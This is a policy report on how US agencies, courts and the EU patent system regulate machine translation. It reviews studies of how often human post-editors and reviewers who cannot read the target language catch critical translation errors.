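In August 2011, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division strongly discouraged machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added", as Spulak reports. If an agency used software anyway, a qualified language professional was to review the translation and make sure it communicated the message correctly.

Later advice varied. In 2021, an interagency group asked only that a human translator proofread content containing "vital information", so an agency could leave the rest of a web page unchecked. The following year, an article on Digital.gov, the government's advice site for web teams, accepted machine translation alone only in very limited emergencies, when an official urgently needed the gist of a text in another language. That use is safer because the official knows that a machine produced the translation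 and can order a better one, which someone reading a public notice usually can't do.

All of this was advice, but the department put similar terms into binding agreements with individual public bodies. California Rural Legal Assistance cites two of these agreements. In one, Fort Bend County promised not to "rely solely" on automatic services for written translations, which leaves room for post-editing. The other, a 2024 settlement with the Cherry Creek School District, defined translation as the work of a human translator, "not automated translation software". Read strictly, this would rule out even a corrected machine draft, which Ohio's courts also rule out.

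### From discouraging software to encouraging it

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language and revoked the Clinton order. The new order let the head of each agency decide what to translate and did not require agencies to stop translating anything.

The Department of Justice pushed agencies further in its follow-up memo of July 14, 2025, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224*, in which Attorney General Pam Bondi announced an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services". For the translations that remained, the department suggested that agencies follow its example and consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", as quoted in Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. Translations were to be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative.

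In 2011, the Justice Department told agencies to avoid machine translation software and to have a professional check the output if they used it. The new memo encouraged agencies to consider the software but gave little detail on handling its risks, according to a Nextgov story excerpted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*. At the time, Digital.gov still advised having a competent human translator check all translations. A cautious agency could reasonably take "responsible use" to include such a check.

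The department also promised to publish new guidance within 180 days, or by about January 10, 2026. On January 20, its website still had a notice that the old materials would be replaced when new guidance came out.

### Two later calls for review

GSA's ordering guide, updated in December 2025, summarises the July memo, including its advice to save money with technology. But the guide also advises against using machine translation for vital documents without "the review and double check of a qualified translator", and warns that doing so may breach an agency's language access plan.

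That warning has limited force because agencies wrote those plans under the order that President Trump revoked, and an agency that has cancelled its plan can't breach it. GSA had cancelled its plan three months earlier. Its *Language Services Policy* (2025) limits help for people with limited English proficiency to "mission-critical circumstances", such as public notices and safety information.

The guide's explanation of the risk is also dated. It warns that machine translations are often word for word, which was a common fault of older systems, but the bigger danger now is mistranslations that read fluently.

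GSA's advice on checking is more useful. It recommends that at least two qualified translators review any translation, and its model quality plan has the contractor identify everyone who approved it. The HHS rule requires neither. In the earlier invented example, one reviewer reduced 200 critical errors to 70, including 10 that the reviewer had introduced. A second reviewer with the same 70% detection rate would miss 21 of those and add 10, leaving 31. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two people reading the same fluent sentence are likely to overlook some of the same errors.

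In May 2026, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan body that advises Congress and the president, published a report on language access for people with limited English proficiency. The commissioners approved it unanimously (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, *USCCR Releases Report on Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency*, 2026). They accepted that machine translation can save money, but concluded that "quality-assurance systems such as human reviewers" are needed to ensure accuracy.

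In their August letter to California's Judicial Council, legal aid groups described this as a call for human reviewers whenever anyone uses machine translation. But the Commission offers human reviewers only as an example of quality assurance, which leaves room for other methods. It also recommends that a second translator or "stakeholders" review translations. A community member who reads only the Vietnamese can point out a confusing sentence but won't notice that a deadline is missing.

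The Commission's evidence on accuracy comes from older products. The Commission cites a 2024 study of patient instructions in which Google Translate mistranslated 41.6% of sentences into Russian and ChatGPT mistranslated 35.6%. The best current models would probably do better. Research on official documents is scarcer than research on patient instructions, but the legal aid groups cite a July 2026 study by Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo that compares translations of vital documents by people, language models and older neural systems.

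### What agencies must obey

| Text | Who it covers | What it requires or advises on machine translation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and its regulations | Bodies that receive federal money | No specific rule, but they must take reasonable steps to provide access | Yes |
| HHS rule under Section 1557 | Health programmes that receive federal money | Qualified review if any trigger applies | Yes |
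| Justice Department settlements | The bodies that signed them | Varies, from no sole reliance on software to human translators only | Yes |
| Executive Order 14224 | Federal agencies | No specific rule | Yes, but it requires no change in services |
| Department of Justice memo, July 2025 | Federal agencies | Consider responsible use | No |
| GSA guide, December 2025 | Agencies buying language services | Have a qualified translator review vital documents | No |
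| U.S. Commission on Civil Rights report, May 2026 | Congress and agencies | Use quality assurance, such as human reviewers | No |

The memo commits the Justice Department to some steps. It contains only "recommended actions" for other agencies, according to *AG Memo to Agencies on Implementing EO* (2025), a summary by the American Immigration Lawyers Association. The White House budget office has separate rules for high-impact uses of AI.

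Title VI covers bodies that receive federal money but not services that federal agencies provide directly. A state office that handles food assistance has a duty under Title VI to help people who don't read English well, while the Social Security Administration does not. The Clinton order had filled that gap. Separate statutes cover a few federal services. After a disaster, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency must make information available in forms that people with limited English proficiency can understand.

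Even where Title VI applies, enforcement has become less likely. Individuals were already limited to suing over intentional discrimination, and a county that publishes a careless translation to save money probably doesn't intend to discriminate. In the July memo, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer rely on its regulations against unintentional discrimination, and directed other agencies to do the same.

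State law can be firmer. A 2022 New York law requires state agencies that serve the public directly to translate their vital documents into the state's 12 most common non-English languages. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2026 would write language access duties for federal agencies into law.

### "Not required" in Virginia

In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's website said that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required", which was automatically translated into Spanish as "not necessary". A commenter later raised this mistranslation with HHS.

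The trouble began with the English word "required", which can refer to a rule, as in "a passport is required", or a need, as in "patience is required". English speakers reading a health department's website would probably assume the first meaning and conclude that the vaccine was voluntary.

Spanish has a clear word for the first meaning, *obligatorio*. *Necesario* can also describe a rule, but it can mean "needed" too. It is a common equivalent of "required", so it isn't surprising that the software used it. In many sentences it would do no harm. People who are told that a required form is necessary, for instance, will still fill it in.

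The difference between "mandatory" and "necessary" mattered because the word followed "not". A vaccine can be voluntary and still be necessary, and public health experts strongly recommended this one. "Not mandatory" is compatible with that advice, but "not necessary" seems to contradict it. The mistake could have led someone to skip the vaccine, which makes it a critical error, although there is no count of how many people read the page or acted on it. The translation was into Spanish, one of the languages that software handles best.

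A reviewer checking quickly could easily have missed the mistranslation. Back-translation would probably have produced "the vaccine is not necessary", which an English-speaking employee might have taken to mean "not required". A bilingual reviewer who compared the sentences word by word might also have let it through. To catch the error, the reviewer had to ask what a Spanish speaker would conclude about getting vaccinated.

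The department could also have prevented the error by writing clearer English, such as "The law does not make you get the vaccine, but we recommend it." Spulak describes a similar problem with a pilot translation tool that kept rendering "court" as various kinds of sports court. Court users were confused, and staff couldn't see why because they didn't read the other language. A list of the ambiguous words an agency often uses would help both its writers and its reviewers.

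Advice limited to vital documents might not have caught the Virginia error. An official using the GSA definition might have classed a page of general information about a vaccine as non-vital, because it is neither an application nor a notice that needs a reply. The accuracy trigger in the HHS rule fits the case much better because it depends on whether a mistake would matter.

### Why a disclaimer is a poor substitute

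A warning that the Spanish might contain mistakes would have done little to help Virginia's readers. It would have applied to the whole website, and nothing about this sentence looked wrong. Readers would probably have ignored the warning rather than distrust every line equally.

A disclaimer is more useful if it gives readers a way to check the translation. A sample notice for California court websites warns that Google Translate can give wrong information and advises readers to ask the court, a self-help centre or a lawyer about their case. This advice helps only if someone they contact can answer in their language. Spulak also recommends that a professional translator prepare the disclaimer, since the people who need the warning can't read it in English.

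The note recommended in the July 2025 memo instead establishes which version is authoritative if the English and the translation differ. If a Spanish letter gives a deadline of June 30 and the English gives June 13, the note supports the agency's position that the reader was late, but it doesn't help the reader learn the correct deadline in time.

Many public bodies don't provide even a basic warning. The Commission examined the websites of 80 randomly selected counties and the food assistance websites of the 31 states where those counties are. The shares it reports work out as follows:

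| Websites | Number examined | Linked to machine translation | Had an accuracy disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State food assistance | 31 | 23 | 3 |
| County | 80 | 38 | 6 |

The researchers did not test the translations' accuracy. They counted translations built into a website separately, but those could have come from software too.

An agency that links to translation software may also have no finished translation to give a reviewer, because the software translates the page when a visitor asks for it. On Georgia's food assistance website, for example, a button reading "¿Habla Español?" opens Google Translate. The wording of the translation can change whenever the agency edits the English or Google updates its system. Google Translate also offers many other languages, but a Chinese speaker would have to guess that the Spanish button leads to Chinese.

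An agency that wants reviewed translations therefore has to save them and have someone check them again after each edit. Doing this for a whole website could be expensive, so a more realistic plan would be to save reviewed versions of only the pages on eligibility, deadlines and health advice, and use the software for the rest.

### Staff who reach for Google Translate

Official policies cover only part of what happens in public offices, because any employee with a phone can use a translation app. Chi-Ser Tran, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told the Commission that some staff use Google Translate even where the rules require them to call a telephone interpreter, because calling means dialling a number, entering an authorisation code and waiting.

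The Commission also surveyed community organisations that work with people with limited English proficiency. One in the Midwest reported that health and social service employees often don't know whether they have to offer interpretation, and either refuse to provide it or use a phone app. Several others described hospitals giving patients tablets with translation software. Only 20 of the 121 organisations replied, and they hear mostly from people who have had trouble, so the survey can't show how common any of this is.

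Asking managers may not reveal how much staff use machine translation either. Spulak reports a survey by the National Center for State Courts in which only one of 11 state language access managers reported any use of machine translation, and that was for English captions. Managers can report which tools their courts have approved, but they may not know what a clerk does when people are waiting and the interpreter line is busy. An anonymous survey of front-line staff would give a better estimate, especially if it included questions about what they had translated and whether anyone had checked it.

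Banning the apps would probably lead staff to use them secretly unless the approved service were nearly as quick. Tran suggested that agencies contract with several interpreting services, so that staff can try another when the first has a long wait. Small changes to office systems may also help. One emergency department added an icon to its tracking board for patients who might need language help, and a form for recording an interpreter's involvement in a few clicks. Appropriate use and documentation of interpreters rose from 35.7% to 64.5%. Some of the increase may reflect better records rather than more interpreting, but a benefits office could try the same approach cheaply.

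## The European patent rule that can end human translation

A 2012 European Union regulation on patents calls for human translation until translation software is good enough, and for twelve years at most. HHS promised to revisit its rule on machine translation as needed, and the Supreme Court of Ohio commented that its ban may change as technology advances, but neither set a date or a test.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention. Its description explains the invention, and its claims define what the owner controls. The European Patent Office (EPO) handles each application in English, French or German. It publishes the granted patent in that language, with the claims translated into the other two.

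Patent owners who wanted protection in several countries used to have to validate the patent in each one, often with a new translation. Since June 1, 2023, they have been able to request a unitary patent instead, which now covers 18 EU countries. The EPO's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025) reports 14,962 requests in the first half of 2025, a rate of about 30,000 a year.

In the long run, owners will not have to supply any further translation unless there is a dispute. Other readers will rely on machine translation. The European Commission's *Commission FAQs 190213* (2013) listed this among the new system's four major advantages. *BREAKING NEWS* (2015), a blog post on the case, reported Spain's argument that the arrangements discriminated against people whose language was not one of the EPO's three. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the arrangements.

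### Translations with no legal effect

For now, Article 6 of *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (2012) requires owners to send a translation of the whole patent with each request. If the EPO handled the application in French or German, the owner must supply "a full translation of the specification of the European patent into English". If the EPO handled it in English, the owner can choose "any other official language of the Union".

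Recital 12, one of the law's introductory paragraphs, states that these translations "should not be carried out by automated means", but Article 6 doesn't specify how owners must produce them. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but aren't binding by themselves, much like the preamble in which HHS first called for post-editing.

The regulation requires no certificate, sets no qualifications for translators and provides no penalty for submitting raw machine output. By June 2025, the EPO had rejected only 92 of 60,073 requests for all reasons combined, so it can't have turned away many machine translations.

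It is also unclear whether a translator may correct a machine's draft. Someone who checks every line has arguably carried out the translation. But recital 12 shows that legislators wanted the EPO to train its translation software on these texts, which is a reason to translate from scratch, because lightly corrected drafts would pass some of the software's own mistakes back to it.

The choice of language also limits the translations' value as training material. Owners of French and German patents must translate into English, which software already handles well. Owners of English-language patents can pick whichever language is cheapest, and have no particular incentive to choose Estonian or Maltese. Other training material is limited too. The survey *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024) describes a collection of matched European patent texts that includes only six of the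 EU's 24 official languages.

The EPO publishes the owners' translations, but under Article 6 they "shall have no legal effect and shall be for information purposes only". Machine translations have the same status under recital 11. An error in either kind of translation can't change what a patent covers, but it can mislead someone who needs to know the patent's scope.

Suppose a patent claims a glue with "no more than 2% water", and the Lithuanian translation says "more than 2% water". A Lithuanian company whose glue contains 1% water would conclude that it was free to sell the glue, when the patent covers it. The mistranslation is a critical error even though the translation has no legal force.

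### Three evaluations and a deadline

Six years after the regulation begins to apply, and every two years after that, an independent expert committee must evaluate "the availability of high quality machine translations" into all the EU's official languages. The Commission then reports to the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and can propose ending the translation requirement. If nobody ends it early, the requirement "shall lapse 12 years from the date of application of this Regulation".

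Counting from June 1, 2023 gives these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2023 | The translation requirement starts |
| June 1, 2029 | First evaluation due, followed by a Commission report and possibly a proposal to end the requirement |
| June 1, 2031 | Second evaluation due, with the same possible outcome |
| June 1, 2033 | Third evaluation due, with the same possible outcome |
| June 1, 2035 | The requirement lapses |

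Legislators had expected the regulation to apply much sooner. It could have applied from January 1, 2014, but had to wait for the agreement that created the Unified Patent Court, which hears disputes over unitary patents. On the earliest timetable, the first evaluation would have been due in January 2020, and the requirement would have lapsed on January 1, 2026.

In 2012, the Council of the European Union justified the twelve-year limit by "the state of technological development". But the twelve years began only when the patent system did, so the system's late start postponed the end of human translation by more than nine years, regardless of how much the software had improved.

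After a favourable evaluation, the Commission still has to propose ending the requirement, and the regulation sets no deadline for a decision on the proposal. If the Council used the same procedure as for the regulation, all the participating countries would have to agree, so one country could keep the requirement in place until 2035. At the 2025 rate, every two years of delay means about 60,000 more translations.

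However, the committee will consist of representatives of the EPO, whose software the committee evaluates, and of organisations that represent users of the patent system. Many of those users would save money on translations if the requirement ended, although they also need to read their competitors' patents. The regulation reserves no seats for translators or specialists in measuring translation quality.

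### Human translation in disputes

Article 4 allows a company accused of infringing a unitary patent to demand a full translation. It can choose an official language of the country where the alleged infringement took place or of the country where the company is based. If the Lithuanian company sold its glue in Finland, it could ask for Lithuanian, Finnish or Swedish. The court can also demand a translation into the language of the case. The patent owner pays for both.

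Recital 8 also rules out automated translation in disputes, and Article 4 has no expiry date, so human translation in disputes will continue after 2035, when owners no longer have to translate every patent. If 1% of the patents led to a dispute that needed one translation, translators would produce about 300 translations a year instead of 30,000. The court itself may not need many, because English is becoming its dominant language, according to the EPO's *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026).

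Article 4 also has a clearer trigger than the HHS rule. Hospital staff must judge in advance whether a text is important or difficult enough to need review, whereas a patent owner can hardly overlook a lawsuit and a request for a translation.

The weakness is that the Lithuanian company may have sold the glue for years before it receives the translation. Article 4(4) partly makes up for this. If the owner claims damages, the court must consider whether, before it received the translation, the company acted "without knowing or without reasonable grounds for knowing" that it was infringing. The article mentions small and medium-sized companies, individuals, universities and nonprofits in particular.

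This should help a company that couldn't read the patent, but the article does not expressly cover one that relied on a faulty machine translation. The glue maker could argue that it had no reason to suspect an infringement. The patent owner might reply that machine translations are for information only and that a careful company would have had the claims checked. Article 4(4) concerns only damages, so even if the court accepted the glue maker's argument, it could still order the company to stop selling the glue.

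### What the committee would have to measure

The regulation does not define "high quality". It sets no score or maximum error rate, and it does not require a comparison with human translators.

Because the machine translations are for information only, the committee could require only that they be correct and understandable, which is roughly the aim of light post-editing. That standard would suit an engineer who wants to know how an invention works. But companies also read patents to find out what they may sell, and for them one wrong word in a claim can matter more than a page of clumsy description. The committee should therefore count critical errors in the claims separately.

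It should also report each language separately, because averages can hide serious problems. *PatTransBench* (Su and Cheng, 2026) tested a model that translates patents between Chinese and each of English, Japanese and Korean, along with compressed versions that are cheaper to run. One compressed version scored about as well as the original in five of the six directions but lost 4.4 BLEU points from Japanese into Chinese. Averaged over all six, the loss would have been less than one point.

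Su and Cheng also asked the model to translate into 38 languages. In Tamil it repeated the word for "moreover" 1,949 times, and in Uyghur it translated the instruction instead of the source text. An automatic check that the model had produced some output passed all 38 languages, and they found the four failures only by reading the results. The 38 languages included only nine of the EU's 24, and the test covered fluency and correct script, not accuracy.

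Consistent terminology is another important measure of a patent translation. If a translation calls the same part a "clip" in one claim and a "fastener" in the next, a reader may think the invention has two parts. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) scores terminology separately in Chinese–English patent translation. Its consistency check tests whether the expected translations of key terms appear at least as often as the original terms. A translation could pass with those terms in the wrong places, so the committee would still need human readers.

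Those readers will disagree with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard but notes that evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. The committee would need at least two readers for each language.

The work would still be manageable. Translating from the EPO's three languages into each of the other 23 official languages gives 69 directions. Patent offices divide technology into eight broad sections, so checking 300 sentences from each section would mean 2,400 sentences per direction and 165,600 in all. Two people spending a minute each on every sentence would need 5,520 hours in total. If a translator needs 20 hours for a patent, this is as much work as translating 276 patents, and the EPO receives that many requests in less than four days. If the readers found no critical errors in one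 direction's 2,400 sentences, the true rate of such errors would probably be below about 0.13%.

The most useful pass mark would be the quality of the human translations that the software is replacing. The EPO already has tens of thousands of these. The committee could have the software translate the same patents and ask patent translators to score both versions without knowing which was which, as Martos and colleagues did with discharge sheets. The owners' translations cover at most 25 of the 69 directions, and some may have started as machine drafts, so the committee would have to commission others. It could then define "high quality" as having no more critical errors than a professional translator makes, which people could check.

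### Preparations for 2029

The EPO launched its free translation service, Patent Translate, in 2012. It used Google's technology and initially translated six languages to and from English, according to EIP's *EPO and Google launch patent translation service* (2012). The service now covers all the EU's official languages. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* reports that a 2023 comparison found it more accurate than ChatGPT on patents, but that result is too old to show which is more accurate now. The committee has to evaluate the EPO's translations even if another product is better.

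In November 2025, the EPO promised to support the committee "in due time" and to "continue" providing high-quality machine translations in all the EU's languages. By saying "continue", the EPO assumed that the translations were already high quality, which the committee is supposed to determine. The EPO gave no accuracy figures and instead cited "massive daily use" as evidence that the arrangements were working, but people also heavily use translations whose errors they can't see.

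Little preparation has been visible since then. The EPO's *Communiqués* (2026) on its governing bodies' March and July meetings do not mention the evaluation. They mention a Commission report on the unitary patent, planned for the end of 2026, but a different regulation requires that report.

Three years is enough time to prepare a good test, but the committee should publish its method and pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could choose a definition of "high quality" that the EPO's software happens to meet.

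### If some languages still fail in 2035

The evaluations can end the translation requirement early but can't extend it. If the committee finds in 2033 that the software is still poor in several languages, the requirement will lapse in 2035 anyway unless the EU changes the law.

Machine translation may well lag behind in some languages. In the 2025 WMT round, the best system beat the human translation from English into Czech but did worse than the human translation into Estonian. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used a language model to mark errors in test questions that software had translated into 20 EU languages. The translations generally had fewer errors in Germanic and Romance languages than in Baltic and Balkan ones. Quality varied even more between sets of questions than between languages, so the results may not hold for patents.

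However, the only human translations an Estonian reader would lose in 2035 are those of English-language patents whose owners choose Estonian. People who read French and German patents in English are most likely to notice the change, because they now get a human translation every time.

The test therefore doesn't match the requirement it can end. Poor machine translation into Maltese could keep owners paying people to translate German patents into English, even if the software had been doing that well for years. A better rule would end the requirement for each pair of languages once the software passed the test for that pair. It could also require owners to translate at least the claims into languages the software had failed on, which would cost much less than translating whole patents.

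An automatic lapse of the human translation requirement is tolerable for patents because the translations have no legal effect and Article 4 provides for a human translation if there is a dispute. A similar lapse would be much more dangerous in a hospital, where a Somali-speaking patient may act on a mistranslated dose the same evening.

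## What professional post-editors miss

The EU's patent regulation requires a committee to evaluate the translation software. None of the rules that call for human review requires anyone to evaluate the reviewers, although a hospital that hands out a corrected discharge sheet depends on the reviewer as much as on the software. A few experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch, and most found a lower detection rate than the 70% in the first worked example.

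### Thirteen planted errors

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hid critical errors in machine translations and checked whether professionals corrected them. Twelve freelance translators worked from English into Italian and twelve into Dutch. Almost all had more than two years' experience and regularly did post-editing. Over two weeks, each corrected 51 documents, about 6,800 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts.

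The documents contained 325 segments, averaging 21 words, and the researchers planted 13 critical errors in them. They removed a negation, swapped numbers, reversed the meaning of a verb and inserted wrong names and acronyms.

Six of the translators worked without help. The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong, with six people using each of these sources:

- **Human edits:** Three other professionals had already corrected the texts, and the interface highlighted words that at least two of them had changed.
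- **Error detector:** A quality-estimation model called XCOMET, trained on errors that people had marked, picked out the suspicious words.
- **Model uncertainty:** The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and highlighted words whose probability varied a lot between runs.

The table gives the share of planted errors that the translators corrected.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human edits | Error detector | Model uncertainty |
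|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Missing negation | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Swapped numbers | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Reversed verb | 67% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Added text | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Four wrong acronyms (average) | 4% | 46% | 29% | 38% |

Without highlights, the translators made 34 of 78 possible corrections (13 errors for each of six people). With so few people and errors, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. In the rows for single errors, each translator accounts for 17 percentage points.

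The four wrong acronyms pull the average down. Without them, the unaided translators corrected 61% of the errors, and those with highlights corrected 70 to 74%. A reviewer of court notices, which contain few technical acronyms, might therefore correct more than 44% of the errors. But the translators also missed errors of the kind that courts and hospitals worry about. Only one of the six unaided translators corrected the swapped numbers, and three of the six left in a sentence saying that a study had found significant differences when the English said it had found none.

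Highlighting an error did not ensure that anyone corrected it. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet the translators using it left 40% of them in place. They had some reason to be sceptical of the highlights, since they changed only 20 to 25% of the highlighted text.

Highlights may also draw attention away from unmarked text. The error detector did not mark one piece of added text, which all six unaided translators corrected but only three of the six using the detector did. With one error and twelve translators, the difference could be chance, but it would still worry an agency that wanted its reviewers to concentrate on the sentences its software flags.

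Highlighting possible errors did not make the translators consistently faster. Their speed varied more with the individual than with the highlights, and the effect of the highlights depended on the text. Sarti and colleagues compared the same people with and without highlights. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of them were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times.

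The improvement on planted errors did not clearly extend to ordinary ones. Other professionals marked the errors in 148 of the segments, before and after editing. The raw Italian translations had 55 major errors. An average of 19 remained after unaided editing, 28 with the error detector and 42 with the uncertainty highlights. The raw Dutch translations had 39 major errors. An average of 24 remained after unaided editing, 30 with the error detector and 18 with the highlights. Each average comes from only three translators, so one unusually careful or careless person could explain much of the difference.

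Across both languages, unaided editing reduced major errors by 54%, from 94 to 43. This is a net figure, since it includes any errors the translators introduced, but it suggests that the 44% for planted errors was not a fluke.

Most of the translators who had highlights said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". But their correction rate for the planted errors suggests that the highlights did help. If a hospital asks its reviewers whether a tool helps them, their answers may therefore be sincere but wrong.

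### Knowing the language and knowing the subject

Minder and colleagues compared two groups of reviewers with different expertise. One group was sixteen experts in language technology, and the other was four people whom the researchers call translators, although they included students and professors. Both groups corrected French machine translations of the same 24 English abstracts, with instructions to make them fit for a French journal.

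| What happened | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a machine error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a machine error untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Introduced an error into correct text | 33 | 26 |

From these counts, the experts corrected 72% of the machine's errors, but the translators corrected only 54%, probably because many of the errors concerned technical terms. A fluent French sentence with the wrong term looks fine to someone who doesn't know the field.

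However, the experts also had the advantage that many of them already knew what the text was supposed to mean, because the researchers had encouraged them to correct abstracts of their own papers. A doctor checking a colleague's discharge sheet would have less of that help. The experts' finished texts were better overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors concerned meaning rather than language.

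These figures cover errors of every severity, from a clumsy preposition to a false statement, so they don't measure how often post-editors catch critical errors. But they suggest that a qualification in translation is not enough for technical documents, which supports the HHS rule's requirement of specialist vocabulary.

### Better drafts leave harder errors

*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, compared drafts of different quality. Professionals corrected machine and human translations, then expert raters marked the errors. The texts were 460 English passages translated into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences translated into English. The table covers the German translations, and its last column is calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

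| Draft | Passages the post-editors changed | Major errors before | Major errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-ranked system | 87% | 470 | 276 |
| Best system | 68% | 211 | 202 |
| Human translation | 35% | 263 | 256 |

Post-editing removed 41% of the major errors from the weaker system's drafts but only 4% from the best system's. The post-editors may have noticed more than 4% of the errors in the best system's drafts. They might have corrected many and introduced almost as many new ones, and different raters might have disagreed about what counted as major. Either way, readers of the post-edited versions of those drafts would have met almost as many major errors as readers of the raw versions.

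The post-editors still improved the text, raising the share of error-free passages from 33.5% to 45.7%. Much of their work evidently went into fixing minor errors, which makes a translation more pleasant to read but does little for safety.

The Chinese-to-English results were less extreme. Liu and colleagues scored each passage for errors, giving more points to more serious ones. Post-editing lowered the average score by 44% for the mid-ranked system and 16% for the best one. The best German drafts came from GPT-4 in 2023, and current models are much better. The experiment doesn't show what proportion of a current model's errors a post-editor would remove, but it gives no reason to expect a higher proportion.

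#### Errors that survive a second pass

GSA's guide recommends that at least two qualified translators review a translation. Liu and colleagues tested a second human pass only on human translations. In German, the average error score fell from 3.79 to 3.53 after the first pass, then rose to 3.70 after the second. In English, it fell from 2.05 to 1.91, then to 1.82. Neither change in score after the second pass was statistically significant, even though a different professional did that pass.

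This result only weakly supports paying a second reviewer to do the same job as the first. Machine drafts have other kinds of errors, so the result might be different for them, but the experiment did not test this. A second pass is also expensive. The researchers assumed that post-editing costs 60% as much as translating from scratch, so each extra pass would add another 60%.

A language model removed 28% of the major errors from the German human translations, while human post-editors removed only 3%. But on the best machine drafts, the model increased the number of major errors by about 9%. People and software seem to miss different errors, so review may be most useful when a person checks a machine translation or software checks a human one.

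The researchers suggest that post-editors overlook errors in human translations because the writing follows familiar patterns. They didn't test this. If they are right, reviewers will find machine errors harder to catch as machine output becomes more like human writing.

#### A blind test from 2020

An older experiment at an insurance company had different results on how professionals treat human and machine text. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) gave ten in-house translators documents translated from German into English, French or Italian. A professional had translated half of the segments and software the other half, but the researchers told the translators that everything was machine output.

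The translators edited 28% of the machine segments and 24% of the human ones. In English and French, they edited noticeably more of the machine segments, while in Italian they edited slightly more of the human ones. They flagged omissions in 18 machine segments and 19 human ones. One translator complained that the software had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had written.

Fischer and Läubli did not know how many errors the documents contained, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Their experiment does show that professionals found plenty to correct in a colleague's work when they thought a machine had produced it. That belief may have made them equally suspicious of every sentence. The researchers proposed but did not run a reverse test, in which translators would believe that machine output came from a person.

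### Reviewers who cannot read the translation

In many hospitals and offices, the person deciding whether to use a machine translation can't read it. They can't post-edit it, and would not count as a qualified translator under the HHS rule. They can only release the text or hold it back. Two experiments have tested whether software can help them choose.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese version, and decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They made every decision first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality-estimation label, which rated how much of the meaning the translation kept, and the other 35 saw a back-translation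 into English.

Three bilingual physicians had judged the accuracy of each translation and how much harm it could do. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on some of the riskier sentences.

| Topic of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Quality estimation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
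| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Draining a knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Painkiller, drinking and driving | Moderate | 43% | 71% |
| Fainting | Moderate | 23% | 80% |

Back-translation was clearly better for these sentences. In the epilepsy example, the drug plan included a "clonazepam bridge", a short course to cover a gap in treatment, and the Chinese referred to something like an actual bridge. Such nonsense usually remains visible when software translates it back. Quality estimation was less reliable, partly because the model's output to physicians marked two of the nine most dangerous translations as consistent with the English.

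Quality estimation did better on a different measure, which adds points for confident right answers and deducts them for confident wrong ones. Physicians' scores improved significantly when they saw the quality labels but not when they saw back-translations. The main reason is that the labels helped more with translations that were fine, which it is also a mistake to withhold.

After the experiment, physicians rated their confidence in using each tool for clinical work on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave quality estimation an average of 2.6 and back-translation 1.6, so they had more confidence in the tool that was worse at exposing dangerous errors. Back-translation also had failures. On a sentence telling patients to avoid aspirin and similar painkillers, only 31% of the physicians who saw the back-translation decided correctly.

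The experiment made the decision easier in some ways than it would be on a ward. The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal concerns. They also chose sentences likely to be mistranslated, so the physicians saw bad translations far more often than they would in ordinary work.

#### Four kinds of help

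In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested 73 members of the public in the United States, all English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants read 20 sentences of COVID-19 information with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed bilingual review. Half of the translations were safe. Most of the others contained a critical error that the researchers had planted.

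Each participant decided alone first, then saw one of four kinds of help. Highlighted errors and back-translation were the two familiar kinds. The third was a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality. The fourth was a software-generated table of questions and answers. For the sentence "Your hearing is on June 13", the table might include the question "When is the hearing?" with one answer based on the English and another based on the back-translated Spanish. If the answers were June 13 and June 30, they would appear in a colour that signalled a mismatch.

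| Help | Unsafe translations sent for review | Safe translations shared | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 73% | |
| Highlighted errors | 55% | 75% | 10% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 81% | 7% |
| Explanation | 68% | 71% | 13% |
| Questions and answers | 69% | 85% | 8% |

Without help, the participants would have shared almost half of the unsafe translations. Highlights made little difference, which isn't surprising, since they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. The question-and-answer table worked best, but people using it still approved 31% of the unsafe translations.

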